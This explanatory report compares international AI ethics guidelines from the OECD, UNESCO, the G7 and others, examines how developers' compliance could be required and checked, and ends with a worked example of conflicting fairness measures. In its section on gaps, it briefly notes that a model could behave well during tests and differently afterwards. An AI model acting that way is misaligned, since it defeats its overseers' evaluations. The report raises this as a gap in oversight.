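# Requiring AI developers to follow internationally recognised ethical guidelines: which guidelines, and how compliance is checked

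## What makes an AI guideline internationally recognised, and whom does it bind?

Internationally recognised ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments have agreed how people and organisations should build and use AI systems. The first came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The contents of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) are usually called the OECD AI Principles. In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

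None of these texts is law. The OECD and UNESCO wrote theirs mainly for governments, which are free to decide how far to follow them. Anyone who wants to require AI developers (the organisations that build or train AI models and systems) to follow the guidelines therefore has to add a binding obligation.

### How a text comes to count as recognised

No court or treaty defines "internationally recognised". In practice, the phrase refers to texts that states have adopted together, as opposed to the many written by companies, professional bodies and campaigners. The 2018 Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence belong to the second group. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes them as twelve principles for policymakers and lists experts and civil society groups from countries as far apart as Fiji, Ghana and Nepal among the participants. The guidelines were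 therefore international, but no government had endorsed them.

The OECD's text began with a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported 42 signatories, 36 of them OECD members. The signatories included the United States but not China. At a summit in Osaka in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text.

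UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on 23 November 2021. The G7 began the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and issued its Code of Conduct on 30 October. The OECD has since revised its text twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. On 3 May 2024 it amended the principles themselves, with new wording on misinformation, misuse, and the means to override or shut down a system that behaves badly.

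| Text | Date | Governments behind it | Addressees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | May 2019, revised November 2023 and May 2024 | 47 Adherents | Adherent governments, with a separate appeal to "AI actors" |
| G20 AI Principles | June 2019 | G20 leaders | Governments |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | UNESCO's member states | Member states, with "ethical guidance" for AI actors |
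| G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct | October 2023 | The G7 | Organisations that develop advanced AI |

UNESCO's text has the most governments behind it, and the text addressed most directly to developers has the fewest. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) counts 193 countries behind UNESCO's. Campaigners who cite worldwide agreement are usually talking about a different document from those who cite a code for AI companies.

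In December 2023, the OECD Recommendation had 46 Adherents, meaning states (or the European Union) that have formally accepted it, according to the OECD (2024) in a report to its governing Council: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's undated overview page puts the number at 47, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gave the same figure in October of that year. The current number may be 48, because Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) placed the kingdom among ten Adherents from outside the OECD. The membership of the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD put at 46 countries in February 2026, is a separate count. India and Senegal, for example, belong to the partnership but were not on the 2023 list of Adherents.

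### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers divide such texts into hard law and soft law. Hard law is a statute, regulation or treaty in force that creates legal duties. Soft law is an agreed text that sets out expectations but that no court can enforce as such. All four texts in the table are soft law.

The OECD's AI principles are set out in a Recommendation. The OECD describes its Recommendations as not legally binding, but says they represent "a political commitment" and carry an expectation that Adherents "will do their best to implement them". A government that adheres and then does nothing breaks no law, though it may embarrass itself in front of its peers. The OECD Council can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and has used them to control cross-border movements of waste. Even a Decision on AI would have bound only states, not companies.

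A Recommendation was a normal choice for the OECD, which counted 270 of its legal instruments in force and noted that the vast majority are not binding (OECD, 2025). It says members still implement them to a high degree, and credits the evidence behind them, adoption by consensus, and support from toolkits and periodic reviews. That may well be right, but the OECD is judging its own work, and its claim is about governments, so it does not establish how far a developer will comply without a legal duty.

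UNESCO likewise distinguishes recommendations from conventions, which are binding. Its General Conference recommended that member states apply the AI text "on a voluntary basis", through "whatever legislative or other measures may be required" under their own constitutions. It also asked states to engage "all stakeholders, including business enterprises", so that companies play their part, but it is again up to states to act.

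Developers appear in both texts. In one paragraph of the Recommendation, the OECD Council recommends that Adherents promote and implement the principles, and in the next it "calls on all AI actors" to do the same, according to their roles. "AI actor" is the guidelines' term for anyone with an active part in the life of an AI system, from designer to operator. The second paragraph creates no obligation on companies, although a reader could easily think it does. The Recommendation does not bind even the governments that accepted it, no company is a party to it, and its principles use "should" throughout.

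UNESCO is more explicit about its audience, addressing the Recommendation to member states, both as lawmakers and as AI actors in their own right, and offering everyone else "ethical guidance". It does expect all actors to respect its values and principles "in the first place", with new legislation where needed. Critics can publicly hold a company to that expectation, but a judge could not enforce it unless another law made it binding. UNESCO's definition of an AI actor also includes individual programmers and end-users, which makes it too broad to be a good guide to who should be legally liable.

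The OECD has since published detailed guidance for companies, but this does not change their legal position. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which the OECD approved in January 2026, sets out six steps for enterprises to find and deal with the harms they may cause or be linked to. It is intended for a wide range of enterprises, including data suppliers, chip manufacturers, investors and firms outside the technology sector that only use AI. The guidance describes the standards it is based on as "voluntary principles for responsible business conduct", and adds that domestic law may cover the same matters. A developer may therefore have a legal duty not to discriminate, for example, even though the guideline on the same subject is voluntary.

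### From the text to the developer

When a guideline does reach a developer, usually governments first agree on a text, then a state passes a law based on it or encourages companies to follow it, and finally the company changes what it does.

The OECD's definition of an AI system began as soft law and is now part of binding European law. The OECD revised it in November 2023, and the European Union adopted the updated wording in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act is an EU regulation, which, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain, needs no further measures from the member states and binds private companies directly, whereas most international instruments apply only to governments. A company that sells an AI system in Europe must now work out whether its product fits the definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists supplying vocabulary in this way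 as one of the practical uses of soft law. The OECD supplied only the definition, however, and the European legislature set the company's duties and could have attached different ones to the same wording.

Other states have taken a softer approach. The OECD reports that the cross-sectoral AI principles of Israel and the United Kingdom reflect its own, and that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye built national strategies or governance frameworks on them. Uruguay has engaged companies more directly by setting up a business council on AI ethics with UNESCO's backing, which Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America’s first national AI ethics business council* describes as a platform to connect firms, universities and public authorities. Such a council may change what its members do, but only by persuasion.

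The sequence can fail at any stage. A state may stay outside the agreement, as China did with the OECD text in 2019, leaving developers there under a government that has made no such commitment. The G20 and UNESCO texts fill part of that gap, but they are no more binding than the OECD's.

A state may also accept the text and carry out only the parts that require nothing of developers. Half of the OECD Recommendation concerns public policy: investment in research, digital infrastructure, a supportive policy environment, skills and international co-operation. A government that funds laboratories and retrains workers is therefore implementing the Recommendation. In January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, about 850 of them from Adherents and the European Union, and 41 Adherents had a national AI strategy. These figures are good evidence of government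 activity, but they include research budgets as well as rules, and governments supply the data themselves through a survey that national contact points fill in twice a year. The same report found that mechanisms to monitor and evaluate national strategies were "still rare".

A company can legally decline to follow a guideline that a state only encourages. If the state writes the guideline into law, the company might still break it, so someone has to detect violations. Some developers adopt a guideline without any prompting from a legislature, as the G7 hoped they would when it addressed its Code to them. Treaties bind the states that join them and mostly reach companies through national law.

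### Endorsing, promising and following

It is easy to confuse three claims: that a state has endorsed a guideline, that a company has promised to follow it, and that the company does follow it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A state's endorsement is the easiest to establish, since the OECD publishes a list of Adherents, but it is the least informative about developers. In June 2025, the Saudi Gazette reported that Saudi Arabia had adhered to the OECD Recommendation and that the national AI authority had accredited more than 45 AI companies. Both statements can be true even if none of those companies has agreed to follow the OECD's principles, and the report does not describe the accreditation as a test of whether they do.

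Establishing that a company has made a promise requires the company's own words, and the wording matters. A company that says "We support the OECD AI Principles" commits itself to very little, but if it says "We will publish a test report before each release", an outsider can later check whether it did.

Whether a company follows a guideline is the hardest of the three to show, because the evidence lies in training data, test results, internal decisions and the product's behaviour, and the company holds most of it. In February 2025 the G7 launched a reporting framework, run through the OECD, for developers to describe their practices against the Hiroshima Code. The OECD calls the framework voluntary and expects it to make companies' measures against risk easier to compare. Companies write and publish these reports themselves and no outsider has checked them, so they are more than a promise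 but don't prove what a company has done.

A developer that hasn't promised to follow a guideline isn't necessarily behaving badly. One that has never mentioned UNESCO may test its systems for bias more carefully than one that quotes UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on its website.

### What a requirement has to fix

To turn any of these texts into a real requirement, a legislator, a regulator or a customer drafting a contract has to decide who must comply, what they must do, what evidence will show that they have done it, and what happens if they haven't.

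The OECD Recommendation addresses all AI actors, according to their roles. This is sensible as an ethical principle but too loose for a binding duty. If a bank uses another firm's model to screen loan applicants and the model discriminates, both companies are AI actors, and the Recommendation does not divide the responsibility between them. A rule would have to specify which of them must test the model and which must answer the rejected applicant. Differences in companies' size and function make responsibility even harder to assign. In its 2026 guidance, the OECD sorts enterprises into three groups by activity but warns that the groups overlap, because one company may design chips, collect data and build models.

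The content of the duty also needs to be specific. Under the OECD's transparency principle, AI actors should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". One developer could publish a page and another a hundred pages, and both could claim to have complied. A requirement would name the document, list its contents and set a date.

Someone must also be able to check whether the developer has complied. The OECD asks AI actors to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries, but it does not say who may inquire or what inquirers are entitled to see. A requirement could be met by the company's own statement, or it could call for an audit, which is an examination against stated criteria, and the two can lead to very different findings about the same company. An audit is independent only if the examiner has no stake in the result.

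The last element is the consequence of a failure, which could be a fine, an order to withdraw the product, compensation for the people harmed, or the loss of a contract. The guidelines attach no penalty to a developer that ignores them. The OECD's 2026 guidance relies on commercial reward. It argues that responsible firms find it easier to raise capital and win customers, and that business buyers increasingly ask about AI risk before they sign. This gives a developer a reason to satisfy investors and buyers, but does much less to protect other people affected by the product, such as a rejected loan applicant.

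## What do the main guidelines ask of a developer?

The OECD, UNESCO and the G7 all ask developers to manage risks, respect human rights and explain what their systems can do, but some go into much more detail than others. The OECD sets out its five principles in under two pages. UNESCO's text is much longer and includes a few outright prohibitions. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* comes closest to a list of tasks. Neither the OECD nor the G7 sets numerical targets or deadlines for developers.

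### The OECD's five principles

The broadest principle concerns inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone involved with AI should pursue "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet", such as less inequality and better protection of nature. The OECD added environmental sustainability by name in 2024 but gave no way to measure it. It is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had broken this principle.

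The principle on human rights and democratic values covers non-discrimination, privacy and internationally recognised labour rights, and applies from the planning of a system to its retirement. Developers should build in safeguards, such as the capacity for human oversight. Since 2024, developers have also been expected to guard against risks from misuse, whether deliberate or not, and from uses they never intended, so a developer that follows the principle can't simply blame a customer for using the product wrongly.

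In its transparency principle, the OECD asks that people be able to learn what an AI system can and cannot do, and know when they are dealing with one, including at work. They should also get a plain account of the data and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". Anyone harmed by an output should have enough information to challenge it.

Under the OECD's principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should pose no "unreasonable" risk in normal use or foreseeable misuse. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can do this by switching it off. But a developer cannot switch off copies of a model after other people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that are set in training and make the model work),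 and the OECD does not explain how that developer could comply.

Under the last principle, accountability, developers should keep their work traceable and manage risk systematically in "each phase of the AI system lifecycle on an ongoing basis". The OECD expanded this wording in 2024 and moved it here from elsewhere in the text. The developer would have to review the data when collecting it, the model when building it, and the product once customers were using it, not just once before launch.

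### UNESCO's principles and prohibitions

UNESCO starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then derives ten principles:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
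- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance

Most of these overlap with the OECD's, but under the proportionality principle a developer should first consider whether to use AI for the task at all. The method should suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and rest on "rigorous scientific foundations". A company selling software that judges job applicants' honesty from their faces would have to show that the science supports it.

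Some of UNESCO's clauses are specific enough that a firm could breach them. Paragraph 26 rules out using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which usually means rating people on their general conduct. A firm that built a citizen-rating system for a government would struggle to show that it had complied. However, the paragraph defines neither term, so a police force could argue that its camera network is targeted and therefore not mass surveillance. The paragraph also concerns the use of AI, so it applies more directly to deployers than to developers.

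Under paragraph 51 of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, AI actors should broadly test systems "identified as potential risks to human rights" before releasing them, in real-world conditions if needed. The tests form part of an Ethical Impact Assessment, for which UNESCO has since published a method. UNESCO does not specify who should identify the risky systems. If that is left to developers, a developer that never looks for human rights risks will never have to run the tests.

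Two other clauses are clear but concern governments. Under paragraph 35, member states should ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. Under paragraph 68, they should not give AI systems legal personality. A developer cannot violate either clause, since only a state can write liability law. But if states follow them, a developer will not be able to escape liability by blaming the system.

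UNESCO's most practical demand may be that people should be able to obtain the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision (paragraph 38). An outsider could check fairly easily whether a company has such a person.

### The G7's eleven actions

The G7 wrote its Code for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, which are large models that serve as the basis for many products. It set no threshold of computing power or capability, so a developer a little behind the leaders must judge for itself whether the Code applies. The eleven actions are:

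1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development, including before and after release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities after release and, "where appropriate", deal with incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.
4. "Work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
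5. Write, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks, "where technically feasible".
8. Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise AI systems that address the world's greatest challenges, notably the climate crisis, health and education.
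10. Help develop international technical standards and, "where appropriate", adopt them.
11. Take "appropriate" measures on input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action, which is the most detailed, says developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should test in secure environments at several points, particularly before release, and document the results. The G7 also lists risks to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

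The third action is the easiest to check from outside. It calls for a transparency report on every significant new release. The report should include details of safety evaluations, important limitations, the system's effects on society, and the results of red-teaming. A reader can see whether the report exists and covers these subjects. The actions on research priorities and global challenges are the hardest to check, because a company could call safety research a priority whether it spent one per cent of its budget on it or thirty.

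### Five demands side by side

The table compares the texts on five matters, with their own qualifying words in quotation marks.

| Matter | OECD | UNESCO | G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Systems "should" be robust and safe, with risk management in every phase; no separate demand for tests before release | AI actors "should" test systems that may threaten human rights before release, in real-world conditions "if needed" | Developers "should" use internal and independent external tests, above all before release, and consider the listed risks "as appropriate" |
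| Disclosure about data | Plain information on data sources, "where feasible and useful" | Transparency "may" require sharing code or datasets where human rights are under serious threat | Training data is not on the list of contents for transparency reports; measures on input data "could include transparency" |
| Human oversight | Safeguards "appropriate to the context"; means to override or decommission a system, "as appropriate" | A human "should" make the final decision where effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake | No specific provision |
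| Remedy for those harmed | Information that lets people challenge an output | Reasons, review by a member of staff, and "effective remedy" for discrimination; states "should" ensure redress | No specific provision, but a reference to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights |
| Environmental cost | A general aim of environmental sustainability | Companies "should" assess and reduce carbon footprint, energy use and the impact of raw material extraction | Developers "work to proactively manage" environmental and climate impacts |

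The G7 Code has the most demanding provisions on testing, and the UNESCO Recommendation has the most demanding ones on remedy and the environment. If a government made only the G7 Code compulsory, someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system would gain no new way to contest the decision. If it chose the OECD Principles instead, a developer could argue that it had managed its risks without running any particular test.

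The G7 Code has no provision on human oversight, which is surprising because it covers the systems that people may find hardest to control. The G7 says the Code builds on the OECD Principles, and may have relied on them to cover oversight. But the OECD did not add its wording on override and decommissioning until May 2024, six months after the G7 issued the Code.

### What the qualifiers take away

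Almost every demand on developers uses the word "should", which expresses an expectation and leaves room for exceptions. UNESCO sometimes uses "must", for example when it tells AI actors to comply with environmental law and companies to respect human rights instruments, but there it is largely restating duties found in other law. The G7 Code uses "must" only once, to say that states must meet their human rights obligations.

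The G7 also uses weaker wording than "should", as when developers "are encouraged" to manage the quality of training data and to protect copyright. It is hard to say that a company that does neither is in breach, although the action containing this wording ends with an instruction to comply with applicable law.

The phrase "where technically feasible" gives a developer limited room to avoid a demand, because feasibility is a factual question that an expert can help to settle. For example, a developer will struggle to argue that it cannot watermark images if its competitors do so reliably. The OECD's "where feasible and useful" is looser, because the developer can also decide that an explanation would not be useful. The OECD also uses "consistent with the state of the art", which could make a demand stricter as better methods become available.

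The phrase "as appropriate" weakens the Code's commitments most, because it leaves the decision to the developer without a criterion for making it. In the Code's first action, organisations commit "to devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate". A company could decide that testing for biological weapons was inappropriate for its model, skip the tests, and still claim to have followed the Code.

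There is a good case for flexible wording. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and a film recommender does not need the same oversight as a system that diagnoses cancer. The weakness is that only the developer has to be satisfied that a measure is appropriate. Even requiring developers to write down why they skipped a test would give outsiders something to examine.

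### What comparisons of the guidelines have found

According to Golpayegani and colleagues, early descriptive reviews of AI ethics documents repeatedly found the same principles, including transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and human control. A well-known early comparison is *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, published by Jobin and colleagues in 2019.

A study from October 2026 examined 13 documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher read six of them closely and marked the important concepts, and software then searched all 13 for recurring topics. The researcher found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six documents. UNESCO's text contained 49 of the concepts and the OECD's contained 39.

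Golpayegani and colleagues describe a problem of "same terminology, different values", in which institutions all endorse "trustworthy" or "human-centric" AI but mean different things by it. They also found that the documents they studied pay too little attention to AI's environmental impact, with recent EU texts among the weakest. The study is a limited guide to what developers must do, because EU bodies issued eight of the 13 documents, the G7 Code was not among them, and counting concepts does not show how demanding each text is.

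Labour rights are another gap. A 2026 working paper from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets international labour standards, cites a review of 245 AI ethics guidelines. More than 60% of them discussed AI in the context of work, but fewer than 20% mentioned the ILO or its standards, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026). Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan, who wrote the paper, also saw no clear equivalent in AI ethics frameworks to the right of collective bargaining. They think this is because AI ethics concentrates on individuals.

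*Governing AI in the World of Work*, the review behind these figures, covers documents from public and private bodies and relies partly on language models to classify them. It found that slightly more guidelines refer to the ILO's fundamental principles implicitly than name the organisation. The OECD's mention of "internationally recognised labour rights" looks like an implicit reference. UNESCO's preamble cites a 1958 convention on discrimination at work, which is an ILO treaty. The G7 Code mentions workers only as people who should learn about AI. The figure of fewer than one in five therefore describes the field as a whole fairly well but can mislead about any one text.

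*The Gender Code* (2025) finds a similar omission in the G7's two Hiroshima documents, the Code and the Guiding Principles. Neither mentions gender explicitly, although their general wording on bias and discrimination could cover it. By contrast, UNESCO devotes a policy area to gender.

### Conflicts, and the gap on severe risks

The texts rarely contradict each other outright, but a developer that tries to follow all of them will run into conflicts, such as the one between openness and security. The G7 wants developers to publish red-teaming results, but also to guard their models closely and protect trade secrets. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could help someone build one. UNESCO accepts that transparency sometimes has to be balanced against privacy, safety and security. It recommends doing this case by case, which leaves each company to decide how much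 to publish.

The most serious gap in the guidelines is their treatment of severe risks from the most capable models. The OECD's principles cover these risks only in general terms such as "misuse" and "undesired behaviour". UNESCO's safety principle is equally general, referring to unwanted harms and vulnerability to attack. The G7 names the dangers but doesn't define the level at which a developer should stop.

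Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can substantially help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Under the Code, the developer should apply "appropriate mitigation", keep records and publish details of its evaluations. The G7 also says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but it does not define "substantial". One company might release the model with a filter while another withholds it, and both could cite the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies promised to set their own risk thresholds.

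The G7 Code asks for transparency reports only on new releases, so a developer that uses a powerful model only within the company isn't asked to publish one. Neither the OECD nor the G7 addresses the possibility that a model could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. If that happened, a developer could complete every test the G7 asks for and publish misleading results in good faith.

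### Who wrote the texts, and who was absent

Most of the world's governments had no part in drafting the OECD Principles or the G7 Code. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, uses "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. It counts only four of them among the OECD's members: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. The paper argues that inviting other countries to sign a text after it has been drafted isn't enough, because the priorities are already fixed.

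The G7 is narrower still, with seven wealthy democracies as members and none from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the package that includes the Code "a promising signal of international alignment", but the alignment they describe is among those seven countries.

UNESCO's process was open to far more countries. Its General Conference, where every member state has a seat, commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019 and adopted it two years later. Even so, UNESCO acknowledged in the preamble that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". The United States, home to many of the leading developers, had no seat because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023.

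Wider participation may help explain why UNESCO asks for more on the environment and remedy than the OECD or the G7 does. UNESCO's broader mandate, which includes science and culture, may be another reason.

### How the African, Southeast Asian and Chinese texts compare

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), published in July 2024, is some evidence that different drafters choose different priorities. It is a non-binding plan with five areas of focus, from harnessing AI's benefits to minimising its risks. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* reports that the strategy divides the risks into four groups: environmental, system-level (such as bias), structural (such as unemployment), and risks to African values. The environmental group includes electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies, neither of which the OECD's principles mention.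 However, the drafting was not wholly separate from the global bodies. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) stayed closer to the OECD. Its guide (ASEAN, 2024) has seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability, which Okolo and Raji consider similar to the OECD's. The guide is more practical than the OECD text, with case studies and a template for assessing risk. It also links the degree of human involvement to the severity and probability of harm. According to a project page of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the drafters used models including American, Chinese, Japanese and British documents, as well as input from industry.

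Companies face no penalty for ignoring the ASEAN guide, because adoption is "entirely voluntary" (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*). The guide covers only "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify or predict. A later guide covers generative AI (ASEAN, 2025), but a section heading in it places frontier and systemic risks under "Future Consideration". ASEAN therefore gives developers less specific direction on the most capable models than the G7 does.

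China announced its own proposals in October 2023, shortly before the G7 issued its Code. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, to use accurate data, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also calls for a testing system based on levels of risk. Most of this is similar to the OECD Principles, but the demand for human control is firmer than anything in the G7 Code.

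The political content is quite different. China stresses national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI, and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. The Initiative names democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but refers to "the rights and interests of humanity" and never uses the phrase "human rights", which is central to the OECD and UNESCO texts. This is an example of the shared vocabulary and differing values that Golpayegani and colleagues describe. China also wants AI technologies to be available "under open-source terms", while the G7 wants developers to limit access to model weights. The two positions are compatible in principle, because the G7 is concerned about theft and unauthorised release, but they encourage developers to do different things.

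The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has 13 points, many of them about infrastructure, data and help for developing countries. It is more specific about environmental impact than the OECD or the G7, and proposes joint standards for AI's energy and water efficiency. It calls for safety measures such as risk assessments, testing, emergency response and ways to trace misuse, but it sets no thresholds either.

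China has since given its proposals an institutional base. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state news agency's summary of the agreement mentions beneficial, safe and fair AI, but no duties for developers. The founding members listed in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) include Russia, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Brazil. Brazil has also adhered to the OECD Recommendation.

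## Can a principle such as fairness or transparency be tested?

Outsiders can test parts of fairness and transparency, but only after someone has defined them for a particular system. The OECD, UNESCO and the G7 left nearly all of those definitions to others. Two developers can therefore endorse fairness, run honest tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

### From a principle to a piece of evidence

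Four steps lead from a principle to something an examiner can check. A requirement states what a developer must do or achieve, and a measure turns that into something to count or observe. A threshold sets the passing result, and evidence shows whether the system met it. The table applies these steps to the OECD's principle of non-discrimination, using an invented system that screens job applications.

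| Step | Example | Choice to make |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI actors should respect non-discrimination | What to do when it conflicts with another principle, such as privacy |
| Requirement | The system must not reject qualified women more often than qualified men | Which groups and which kinds of unequal treatment count |
| Measure | The share of qualified applicants rejected, by sex | How to tell who was qualified |
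| Threshold | The two shares may differ by at most two percentage points | How large a gap is tolerable |
| Evidence | Results on 10,000 past applications | Whose data to use, and who runs the test |

Only the first example comes from the OECD. Another developer could just as reasonably require the system to accept equal shares of all men and all women, whatever their qualifications. As Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), people make a moral choice at each stage of this translation. Wide agreement on a principle therefore does not justify the requirements derived from it, each of which needs its own defence.

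Even deciding which principle a requirement belongs to is a matter of judgement. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) matches 74 types of regulatory requirement to the OECD's five principles. When the OECD moved risk management to the accountability principle in 2024, Giardini and Fritz moved the matching requirements too. The share under accountability rose to 32%, although no country had changed its law.

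*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers and sorted them under 11 ethical principles. Fairness accounted for 46.4% and transparency for 21.1%, while seven principles, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability, shared about 10%. A developer therefore has hundreds of ways to test for fairness but very few to test for respect for dignity.

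Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the limit. Practitioners often use a rule of thumb that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model or dataset, to harm users later experienced. Their search ended in early 2024, so newer work may have narrowed this gap.

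### Fairness in numbers

Fairness has the most measures, and some of them are incompatible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this for tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Such a tool rates each person as high-risk or low-risk, and four quantities describe how it performs for a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
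- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rated high-risk.

They are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number it flags wrongly. If the PPV is 0.8, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by (1 − p)N, the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

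Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffend and only a fifth of group B do.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
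| PPV | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| FNR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| FPR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The developer can truthfully say that a high-risk rating means the same in both groups, since four out of five people who receive it reoffend. Statisticians call this predictive parity, and it is a reasonable test of fairness. But the tool fails another reasonable test: among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in group B. It also fails the 80% rule if a low-risk rating counts as being selected, because 500 people in group A receive one and 800 in group B, a ratio of 62.5%.

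Better engineering will not remove the conflict unless it eliminates wrong flags altogether, because all three measures can otherwise match across the groups only if the base rates are equal. To reduce group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8, the developer would have to let the tool miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 100. It could instead keep the FNR at 0.2 and raise group A's PPV to about 94%, but a high-risk rating would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

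Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial tool used by American courts, rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides had described the tool correctly. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. If the tool had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

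Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Arithmetic can show that a legislator must choose between the tests, but not which one to choose. Someone who worries about jailing harmless people will care most about false positives, whereas a judge who has to act on the rating needs it to mean the same for every defendant. If a law requires only that AI be fair, the developer chooses the test and will probably pick one that its product passes.

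### Easy and hard requirements

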